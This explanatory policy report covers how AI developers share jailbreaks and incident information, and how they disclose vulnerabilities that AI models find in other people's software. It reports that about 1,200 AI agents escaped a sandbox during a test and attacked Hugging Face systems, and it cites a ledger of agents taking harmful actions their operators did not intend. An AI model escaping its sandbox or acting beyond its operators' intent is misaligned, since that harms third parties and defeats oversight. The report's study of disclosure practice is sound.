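The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. If OpenAI shared a jailbreak, Google could train Gemini to resist it and add the prompt to its tests, but could not use the information to make Gemini a more attractive product. This limit is hard to enforce because engineers who learn that a rival's model has a new ability can't forget that it is possible.

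The nine uses don't include warning customers or the public. The agreement is also voluntary, so members don't have to share a jailbreak. If the student emailed her jailbreak to Anthropic, the company could alert the other five members the same day or do nothing, and she might never find out which.

### What the members have shared

Before the agreement, the Forum's staff had tried smaller exchanges. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the staff notified researchers at the other companies.

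Since then, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about a virus that a biologist or a terrorist might ask. In the May brief, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

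These claims come from an organisation that the members support, and they include no figures or named cases. An outsider can't tell whether the members exchanged five jailbreaks or 5,000, whether one company supplied most of them, or whether they still work. Without helping attackers, the Forum could publish yearly figures for the number of items shared in each category, the median time members took to respond, and the share of jailbreaks that still worked 90 days later.

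The exchange the public knows most about concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals who did this in violation of the companies' terms of service. OpenAI confirmed its part, while the Forum, Anthropic and Google declined to comment.

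Models copied through distillation may lack safeguards, so the public has some interest in preventing it. But US officials estimate that distillation also costs the American companies billions of dollars in profit a year, which gives them a strong commercial reason to cooperate. A company that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's chatbot has no such reason to report it. The distillation case shows that members can share information through the Forum, but it is weak evidence that they share as readily when the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

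### Good practice, live threats and failures

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a sandbox during an OpenAI test, and hundreds of them attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. After such an event, developers might share advice on preventing the next escape, a warning while the attack is under way, or an account of what went wrong. These have different audiences and deadlines, though people often call them all "information sharing".

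Good practice is general advice, such as how to seal off a test environment. It stays useful for months and rarely needs to be secret, so the Forum publishes much of its good-practice work. One of its briefs describes a threshold at which a model's biological abilities call for extra safeguards. A fund it manages supported a 322-question test on practical virology that safety teams, regulators and academics can use. Companies can also spread good practice on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competitors can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them.

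A warning about a live threat is specific and urgent. While the agents were attacking, possible targets needed to know within hours which addresses the attacks came from and what they looked like. In most cases the warning should also be private, because a human attacker who reads it can change tactics. The Forum's agreement suits such warnings, but Hugging Face, the victim in this case, isn't a member.

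A company's account of its own failure explains what happened, why, and what the company has changed. This is the hardest of these things to get from a company, because sharing it embarrasses the company for the benefit of others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if the July incident had been its own. Developers can do that only if they know what caused it.

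Developers often don't share the details of incidents. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026 it contained 59 publicly reported incidents, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of the incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in only 12% (about seven). Without the version, other users of the model can't easily tell whether they have the same problem.

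Manifold, the vendor that made this count, benefits if companies worry about agents, and it decided what counted as a full explanation. The 70 days also includes any time before the company noticed the incident, so it isn't comparable with Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The ledger can include only public incidents, so it omits those that companies never disclose or haven't disclosed yet. A company that took 70 days to disclose an incident from September 2026 would have missed the October count, so the true median is probably longer.

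Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is too long, though he accepts that companies need time to fix the flaw first. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, suggests CVE records as a model, though an imperfect one, for what to disclose. A short list of required facts, such as the model, version, cause and dates, would probably help more than a deadline alone, because a company can meet a deadline with a vague statement.

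Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access similar to an employee's, and that their duties include reporting incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. A company finds it harder to stay silent about an incident when outsiders already know about it, but the pressure to disclose is much weaker if the evaluators need its consent to publish.

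### Secrecy, rivalry and liability

A detailed warning can leak, and a report on a dangerous new ability may also reveal what a company plans to release. The Forum therefore keeps the scope of sharing narrow and gives the information to the teams that build defences. This makes leaks less likely, but it also excludes people who could use the warning, such as a hospital whose booking assistant runs on the affected model.

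Competition also gives members a reason not to share. Suppose each of the six members finds ten jailbreaks a year that work on everybody's models. If all of them share, each company knows of 60 instead of ten. A company that withholds its own ten still knows of 60, while its competitors know of only 50, and it avoids the work of writing reports. If every member reasoned this way, nobody would share anything. Regular contact between the same six companies makes this less likely, because members may stop helping one that never contributes. But they would have trouble telling a company that withholds its findings from one that has none.

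The Forum also argues in its brief that companies will share less if they fear fines or lawsuits, and that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator. This is fair for the warnings themselves, since a company would send fewer if it had to notify the government each time it alerted a competitor.

The Forum wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and other minor incidents, and its own channel doesn't yet include governments, so regulators could miss the early signs of a serious problem. Lawmakers could protect warnings that companies share with each other while still requiring a company to report the underlying incident if it is serious enough. A company would then gain nothing by withholding a warning from its competitors.

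### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to raise prices or limit what they produce, so companies can be nervous about any conversation that might look like such an agreement. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ease these fears about cybersecurity by stating that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

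Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, concludes that AI developers are in a similar position when they exchange model vulnerabilities, signs of an attack or methods of defence. Discussing release dates, investment in training or the pace of development is riskier. OpenAI can therefore tell Google, with little legal risk, that a certain prompt gets past its filters, but the two should not agree to delay their next models until March. Of the Forum's categories, capabilities of concern seem closest to these riskier topics, because describing what an unreleased model can do also reveals information about a future product.

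A public dispute in September 2026 obscured this difference. In his first essay, Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that these conversations were about joint limits on the pace of development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

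Six days after the essay, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. As she describes it, their complaint is about the pace of development, not about exchanging jailbreaks.

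Officials responded coolly to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he would meet any developer with a concern, but none had asked. He was also considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

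The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' replies to a question about slowing or coordinating AI releases. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Another feared that new technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance fairly easily. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan.

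Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did. Companies that want to agree on a slower pace therefore have some reason to ask for more than guidance.

The Forum's exchange needs much less. The Justice Department and the FTC could revise the 2014 statement to mention jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum could request a business review letter for its agreement. These steps would also help with distillation, since people familiar with that work told reporters that uncertainty about competition law was limiting it. Distillation is a harder case than jailbreaks because the members are cooperating against companies that compete with them. Until the guidance changes, members can reasonably cite competition law for being cautious about capabilities and distillation, but it is a poor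 reason to withhold information about a jailbreak.

### Developers outside the Forum

The Forum plans to test information sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing a separate body to set safety standards without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Neither plan offers much help to a small firm that uses another company's model for customer service.

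The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, partly to counter distillation. Banks and hospitals already use such centres to warn each other about cyberattacks. A centre for AI could admit deployers as well as developers, but in April 2026 the large developers were still relying on the Forum.

MITRE's ATLAS project, one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, is open to organisations outside the Forum. But its long reporting form is poorly suited to emergencies, and a small firm that wants to warn everyone who uses the same model would have to publish its own warning.

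## Vulnerabilities that AI models find in other people's software

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI receive reports of vulnerabilities in their own products. They also report vulnerabilities that their AI models find in other people's software to the maintainers, a practice known as outbound disclosure. The models now find possible vulnerabilities much faster than people can check and repair them, so the companies have to decide how long to give maintainers before the details become public.

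### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. One early find was a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and host a fake bank website.

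Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source findings on a public dashboard. These are its figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
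| Total reported | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 (12.4% of those reported) |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model finds and no one has yet checked. Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidates, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. They had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic says this is the step that limits its pace.

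The 94.2% applies only to the candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious candidates, so the rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different. The true positives also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner is a free service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who sign up for it. In a smaller test, professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). They judged 85 to be valid and new, 11 to be real but duplicates, and one to be wrong. The dashboard's definition counts duplicates as true positives, so 99% of these findings would qualify, but only 88% would have been new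 to maintainers.

The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports went out after their review. Some of the other findings were probably duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because nobody has had time to report them. Of the reports that maintainers received, 63% had no outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. Anthropic warns that these unreviewed reports may include false positives.

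The 12.4% is the share of reported findings that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched. It doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches. It also understates how often maintainers patch bugs, because some of the 5,087 reports were only days old. An older count allows a fairer estimate. Patrick Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that maintainers had received 1,596 reports by early June. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch almost five months later. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the true unpatched share could be somewhat lower.

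Unreported findings may be a bigger problem. Between late May and November, the number of candidates grew by 14,947 and the number of reports by 3,491, so Anthropic gained more than four candidates for every report it sent. No deadline applies to a real vulnerability while it is waiting for review.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed vulnerability, but outsiders have good reason to doubt a company that only announces large numbers. Anthropic therefore publishes a list, called the ledger, with a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a piece of text. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash.

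Suppose Claude finds a flaw in a video player. Anthropic records the project, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and other details in a fixed format. It publishes only the SHA-3-512 hash of this text in a ledger until the disclosure period ends, then publishes the text itself. Anyone can then calculate the text's hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

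A match proves that Anthropic had this exact description when it published the hash, so the company can't later exaggerate the finding or claim to have made somebody else's discovery first. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash, so it can't quietly drop its mistakes from the list.

The method doesn't prove that a bug is real, or that Claude found it before anyone else did. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published, so a sceptic should rely only on the publication date. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see the hash and the date but never learn what the mistake was. In November the ledger had only 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the candidates.

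### Why VulnCheck counts fewer fixes

The security firm VulnCheck has followed the project since it began. Its researcher Garrity judges the project harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts 217 fixes after seven months, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the meantime.

The 217 fixes and Anthropic's 629 patches come from the same data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while the dashboard's 629 counts every reported finding for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The other 412 have a patch but a different status. Anthropic keeps a finding's details sealed for a while after a patch, which may account for some of the 412, but Anthropic hasn't explained the whole gap.

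The two sides agree about the number of reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* breaks the ledger down into 217 fixed findings, 4,866 reported ones, 193 that maintainers hadn't yet heard about, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The first two add up to 5,083, four fewer than on the dashboard. Garrity's comparison of the fixes with all 37,966 candidates is misleading, because maintainers can't fix bugs that nobody has reported. A fairer criticism is that maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the bugs they were told about.

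Garrity also misreads the duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first. According to Anthropic, "duplicate" in the ledger means that the bug was the same as another of Anthropic's own findings. A finding that repeats an issue already known elsewhere can appear as withdrawn instead.

In October Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. By November the dashboard showed 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The count fell by about as much as the number of duplicates rose, so about a third of the unreviewed reports seem to have described a bug that another report already covered. Maintainers will have spent time identifying these duplicates.

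Garrity's other evidence is that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVE-numbered vulnerabilities he credits to Anthropic. He suggests that the bugs are less dangerous than Anthropic implied. That may be true, but the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the bugs before attackers noticed them, and his figures don't show which explanation is right. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and advertises its product at the end of the article, as Cornelißen points out.

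### The work that lands on maintainers

Projects have had very different experiences with AI-written reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that early AI reports were "appalling" but that Anthropic's were as good as human-written ones, and sometimes better. He particularly values reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

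Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, has had worse results. In May he spent hours checking five vulnerabilities that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and found that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. He later received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still needed assessment. These 34 may not be typical of the 45, since a project has reason to keep a serious report private until it has a fix. Security researchers have also searched curl's code for decades, which leaves fewer real bugs to find.

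Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what Stenberg calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This ends coordinated disclosure for those bugs at curl. The policy is sensible for minor bugs, as private handling takes more work. But the reporter decides how serious a bug is before anyone at curl has looked at it, so a reporter who underestimates a serious one will make it public by mistake.

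Reporters more often overrate severity than underrate it. On 1,868 findings that the outside firms had reviewed, Claude's severity rating matched theirs 88% of the time, according to Anthropic. Most disagreements were over critical ratings, which Claude gave to 302 findings and the firms to only 189. Maintainers disagree with Claude much more. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, and a crash that sounds alarming may require a set-up that nobody has.

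Cornelißen runs a similar, much smaller project that has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits the checks his team makes before sending each report. He may be right, though he has an interest in saying so. His project sent an average of eight reports to each maintainer and Anthropic sent about seven and a half, so the number of reports from one sender doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But Anthropic's reports went to better-known projects, which also receive reports from many other finders.

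### Three policies on when to publish

The companies differ widely on how long to wait. The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the Google Project Zero policy that Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| | Anthropic | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
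|---|---|---|---|
| In force | For reports from 1 January 2027 | Since November 2026 | Since June 2025 |
| Details become public | 30 days after the report for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest | 90 days after the report; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No fixed time; usually when the maintainer agrees |
| If a patch comes early | Full technical details follow 30 days after the patch | The date stays the same unless the maker asks for earlier publication | No fixed time |
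| Extra time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; longer for hard cases | Only in rare cases, such as hardware flaws | Open-ended |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, or 14 with an extension | 7 days, under a general Google policy | OpenAI may publish without consent |
| Effect of severity | Sets the deadline; the maintainer's rating usually prevails | None | No fixed effect |
| Maintainer doesn't reply | A coordinator steps in after 15 days; publication on the usual date | Publication on the usual date | OpenAI may publish or inform a government agency |

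Until the end of 2026, Anthropic's deadline is 90 days for every bug. The new deadline is stricter than anything Anthropic or OpenAI currently imposes on itself, since neither company sets a date after which outsiders may publish flaws in its products.

So far, Project Zero has simplified its disclosure schedule more than it has shortened it. Under its previous *90+30 policy*, the team published a bug's details 30 days after the patch if the patch arrived within 90 days. A bug fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. Both now become public on day 90. In this first stage, quick software makers lose nothing, while slow ones lose the extra month and the 14-day grace period.

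OpenAI explained its choice in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), saying it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take more collaboration and time to fix properly. Anthropic and Google responded to the same progress in AI by giving software makers less time. OpenAI announced its policy in mid-2025, when there was much less evidence that several finders would discover the same bug.

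A deadline also has to be believable. Anthropic said in November that it was still holding reports of serious bugs that had passed its 90-day limit, without saying how many, and gave those maintainers another 30 days. In June, Garrity had counted ten overdue findings and 168 more due to reach the limit within a month. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Project Zero's record suggests that deadlines work because software makers expect the team to keep them, so publishing the overdue reports on time may matter as much as shortening the deadline.

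### One bug under each policy

If Anthropic reports a serious bug to a small open-source project on 4 January 2027, the details are due for publication on 3 February, or on 17 February if the maintainer is making progress and asks for an extension. If the maintainer hasn't replied by 19 January, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. If Project Zero reported the same bug that day, publication would be due on 4 April, while a report from OpenAI would have no set publication date.

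Suppose the maintainer releases a patch on 24 January. Anthropic would publish the full technical details on 23 February, giving users 30 days to install the update. Project Zero would still publish on 4 April, giving them 70 days. Under the 30-day deadline that starts in 2028, users would have only 10 days to install a patch that took the same 20 days to produce.

If the change from 90 to 60 days depends on the date of the report, some bugs reported later would become public sooner. A bug that Project Zero reports on 1 February 2027 would become public on 2 May, but one it reports a day later would become public on 3 April.

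### Why the deadlines are shrinking

Both companies give rediscovery as a reason, and Project Zero adds that attackers can quickly build exploits from patches. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it turned eight into working exploits by itself. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

Because attackers can work so quickly, Silvanovich argues that waiting 30 days after a patch creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the update. Its own experiment partly supports both views. Mythos Preview failed on more than half of the patches, so the details would still have helped an attacker with those, but newer models will probably fail less often. Publishing the details also helps defenders detect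 attacks on systems they haven't yet updated.

Project Zero also moved to a fixed date because it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rules, it had to agree with each maker on whether a bug counted as fixed and whether the grace period applied, which sometimes took several exchanges over one report. With a fixed date, the team can report how users are protected without having to decide whether a bug counts as fixed. This matters more as makers try repairs other than patches, such as temporarily switching off the faulty code.

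In November the security firm Calif found a flaw in the code that Java uses to decode a common data format, and then announced that it would publish early because the details had leaked. Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes the same afternoon, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Administrators who couldn't update could turn off the faulty code with a single option when starting Java. Installing the fixes takes longer because administrators must replace Java in every container that includes it. The month before, a flaw that Calif had found in PHP, another widely used language, had also leaked.

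### How often do two finders hit the same bug?

The case for shorter deadlines depends on the rediscovery rate, and nobody has published a good measurement of it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no number, and neither does Project Zero.

The remaining evidence is suggestive. In the most striking example, a company had already received ten reports in six weeks of the flaw that Himanshu Anand found in its online store, but one example can't provide a rate. In the test of the OSS Scanner, 11 of 97 findings were duplicates, though some of these repeated the scanner's own findings. Garrity noticed that in several entries in Anthropic's ledger, the patch predated the report, which suggests that somebody else had found the bug first. He also cites an OpenSSL vulnerability that the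 company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. All of these cases involve honest finders. Even a careful count of duplicate reports would miss attackers, who matter most but don't announce what they find.

Whether a 90-day or a 30-day disclosure deadline is better depends on how often attackers find bugs that are still secret, as an example with invented numbers shows. Under a 90-day deadline, software makers fix 95 of 100 bugs after two months on average, and the other five become public without a fix. Under a 30-day deadline, makers hurry and fix 90 after one month, and ten become public without a fix. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding each secret bug in any month, they will learn of nine bugs before there is a fix under the 90-day deadline and 12 under the 30-day one. If the chance is 10% a month, they will learn of 23 under the 90-day deadline and 19 under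 the 30-day one. The two deadlines are equally good at a rate just above 5% a month.

Shorter deadlines are therefore right only if rediscovery is common and pressure makes software makers work faster. Anthropic is well placed to determine how common rediscovery is, because it could compare its sealed findings with the CVE records that other finders publish later and report how many match each month.

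### Objections to shorter deadlines

Software makers feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs, and they told Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. The team responded by spreading the change over more than a year. In doing so it accepted part of their argument, since the delay is only useful if makers need time to improve. Anthropic moves from 90 days to 30 in one step, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards, which many organisations must work together to fix.

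The strongest reason for caution is the strain on volunteers. Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will burn out. Silvanovich replied on X that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. IT Pro, which quotes her, doesn't give the number of bugs. Project Zero reports only bugs with a demonstrated impact, and maintainers open its emails first because of its reputation. Its result shows that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline for a modest number of good reports. The 680 projects that Anthropic sent reports to are a harder test, and almost 30% of those reports hadn't yet had a reply.

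Anthropic's policy gives maintainers some relief. Its reports include a suggested patch where possible, and it agrees on a sustainable pace with the maintainer before sending a large batch. Findings without human review, such as those from the OSS Scanner, have no fixed deadline. This protects volunteers, but a real vulnerability can sit in an unread batch indefinitely. Agreeing on a pace has the same drawback, because Anthropic holds back the remaining reports, whose deadlines haven't started.

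Makers also object that Project Zero ignores severity. The team replies, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that severity affects only how much harm a bug does, not how likely attackers are to find it. This is correct but incomplete. In the calculation above, making every bug twice as harmful would double the damage under both deadlines, so the same deadline would still be better. But the reply doesn't address the makers' worry that a deadline on one bug will lead them to neglect a worse one.

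Anthropic's two deadlines only partly address this, since a less serious bug gets just 15 more days. Anthropic also usually accepts the maintainer's rating when they disagree, which will matter often if maintainers downgrade as many findings as Cornelißen's figures suggest. A maintainer could abuse this by rating every bug as medium, but would gain only those 15 days.

### CVE numbers from AI companies

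Dor Attias reported the Ollama memory leak, but the lack of a CVE number delayed the public warning by about two months. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes an experiment that would let leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for vulnerabilities they find in other people's products.

A company in the pilot must have a person validate each finding, provide evidence that others can reproduce, and check for duplicates. It may not assign a number to a flaw in a product whose maker is itself a numbering authority. For any other product, it must first tell the maker, which can choose a different authority. If nobody has assigned a number after 72 hours, the AI company may do so and publish the record.

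Under the rules, a company should also not assign a number if the flaw appears only in a set-up that the maker doesn't support or that hardly matters in practice. Stenberg has been annoyed by reports of such flaws. The CVE Program suggests questions a company could ask its own model, such as whether an environment that allows the attack is likely. It also wants companies to test important products whose makers don't respond to reports.

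Under these rules, an AI company that had found the Ollama flaw could have assigned it a CVE number within days. Attias could not have done so because he worked for a data security company, and the pilot is only for AI developers. The pilot also gives companies some reason to assign CVE numbers too freely, since each CVE record is evidence that their model works. The main safeguard is human validation, which already delays Anthropic's reports.

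The pilot will run for six months and end with a formal review of its benefits, risks and workload. The CVE Program may then extend, change or drop the pilot. The programme has not published any results.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created it, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, according to Mondaq. Taking part is voluntary.

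AI developers and critical infrastructure operators send their findings to Gold Eagle, which checks whether they are real, removes duplicates and decides which need attention first. It then passes them to the software's makers through VINCE, the CERT/CC platform that also receives FLARE-AI's reports. Gold Eagle is also meant to stop companies from scanning the same software at the same time, and to get patches to agencies and infrastructure operators faster. People who find a vulnerability in the ordinary way should still use VINCE directly, and a company under attack should use the existing channels for incidents.

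Removing duplicates is the most useful part of the plan. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each find the same bug in a small project, its maintainer currently gets three reports and has to notice that they match. Only an organisation that sees all three can merge them. It could also count how often reports match, which would give the best available figure for how often separate searches find the same bug.

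The drawback is that one organisation would hold the details of many unfixed vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI's designers avoided a central store partly for this reason. The Department of War's role may add to the concern, because military hackers can use unfixed vulnerabilities. Foreign software makers in particular may want to know who can read the reports.

Companies also need to know whether sharing could get them into legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability and some antitrust claims when they share threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Mondaq advises companies to check whether the Act covers what they do through Gold Eagle and, if not, to look for protection in the terms of participation.

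The agencies have not published how many reports Gold Eagle has received or how many led to a patch. Its effect on maintainers will depend on whether it holds back weak findings as well as duplicates. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August. A clearinghouse that forwards everything would only give maintainers another source of reports to review.

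## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: secure defaults and disclosure as legal duties

Companies choose whether to join the Frontier Model Forum, send findings to Gold Eagle or ship a sandbox that is on by default. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, imposes legal duties on manufacturers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU, wherever they are based. They must ship secure defaults, run a disclosure policy and quickly tell the authorities when attackers exploit their products. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and the other two begin on 11 December 2027.

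### Secure by default, but not the only option

The Act requires manufacturers to sell products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, meaning one fitted to a particular purpose for that customer. A hospital that commissions an agent for its own records system could accept a looser configuration so the agent can reach an old database. A developer can't use the exception for a standard product by adding a clause to every customer's contract.

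This falls short of the 2023 guidelines' ideal of a single secure setting, because users may still loosen the configuration. The Act rules out that ideal for automatic security updates, which must be on by default where appropriate but easy for users to turn off. In effect, the Act makes the guidelines' fallback of a secure default compulsory, and otherwise leaves manufacturers to decide whether to offer only the secure setting.

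The Act does not define "secure by default", so each manufacturer has to work out what it means for its product in a written risk assessment. The assessment must cover intended use and "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes uses the manufacturer never intended but people are likely to adopt. Anyscale used to defend Ray by saying that nobody was meant to expose it to the internet. That defence would be hard to maintain under this rule once thousands of people had done so. Manufacturers must also protect products from unauthorised access, for example with a login, or explain in their technical documentation why the requirement doesn't apply.

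### A disclosure policy with few details

Manufacturers must also "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure" and provide an address for reporting vulnerabilities. Their contact point for users can't consist only of automated tools. They must keep fixing vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years, and provide free security updates.

Once an update is out, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and what users should do. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update, but only if it can justify the delay. This would make most silent fixes illegal. The Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in somebody else's component to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

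The Act leaves open much of what researchers and companies argue about. It sets no time limit for answering a researcher and no disclosure deadline. Bug bounties are optional. The Act encourages member states to protect researchers from prosecution but doesn't require companies to offer a safe harbour. A company with an open-ended policy like OpenAI's could probably comply. But the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues found without any reporting channel will need one by December 2027 if they sell covered products in the EU.

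### Reporting an attack, step by step

The reporting duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into the channel that delivers updates. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A vulnerability that a researcher finds in good faith doesn't trigger the duty, however serious it is, but anyone may report one voluntarily.

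The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission's guidance interprets awareness as having a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. A single customer's complaint would therefore not usually start the reporting period, but the manufacturer must investigate it.

Suppose the maker of a coding agent establishes at 10:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product. By 10:00 on Tuesday it must send an early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the agent is available. By 10:00 on Thursday it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, along with any steps users can take. If it releases a patch on 18 December, its final report is due by 1 January. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month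 of the 72-hour notification.

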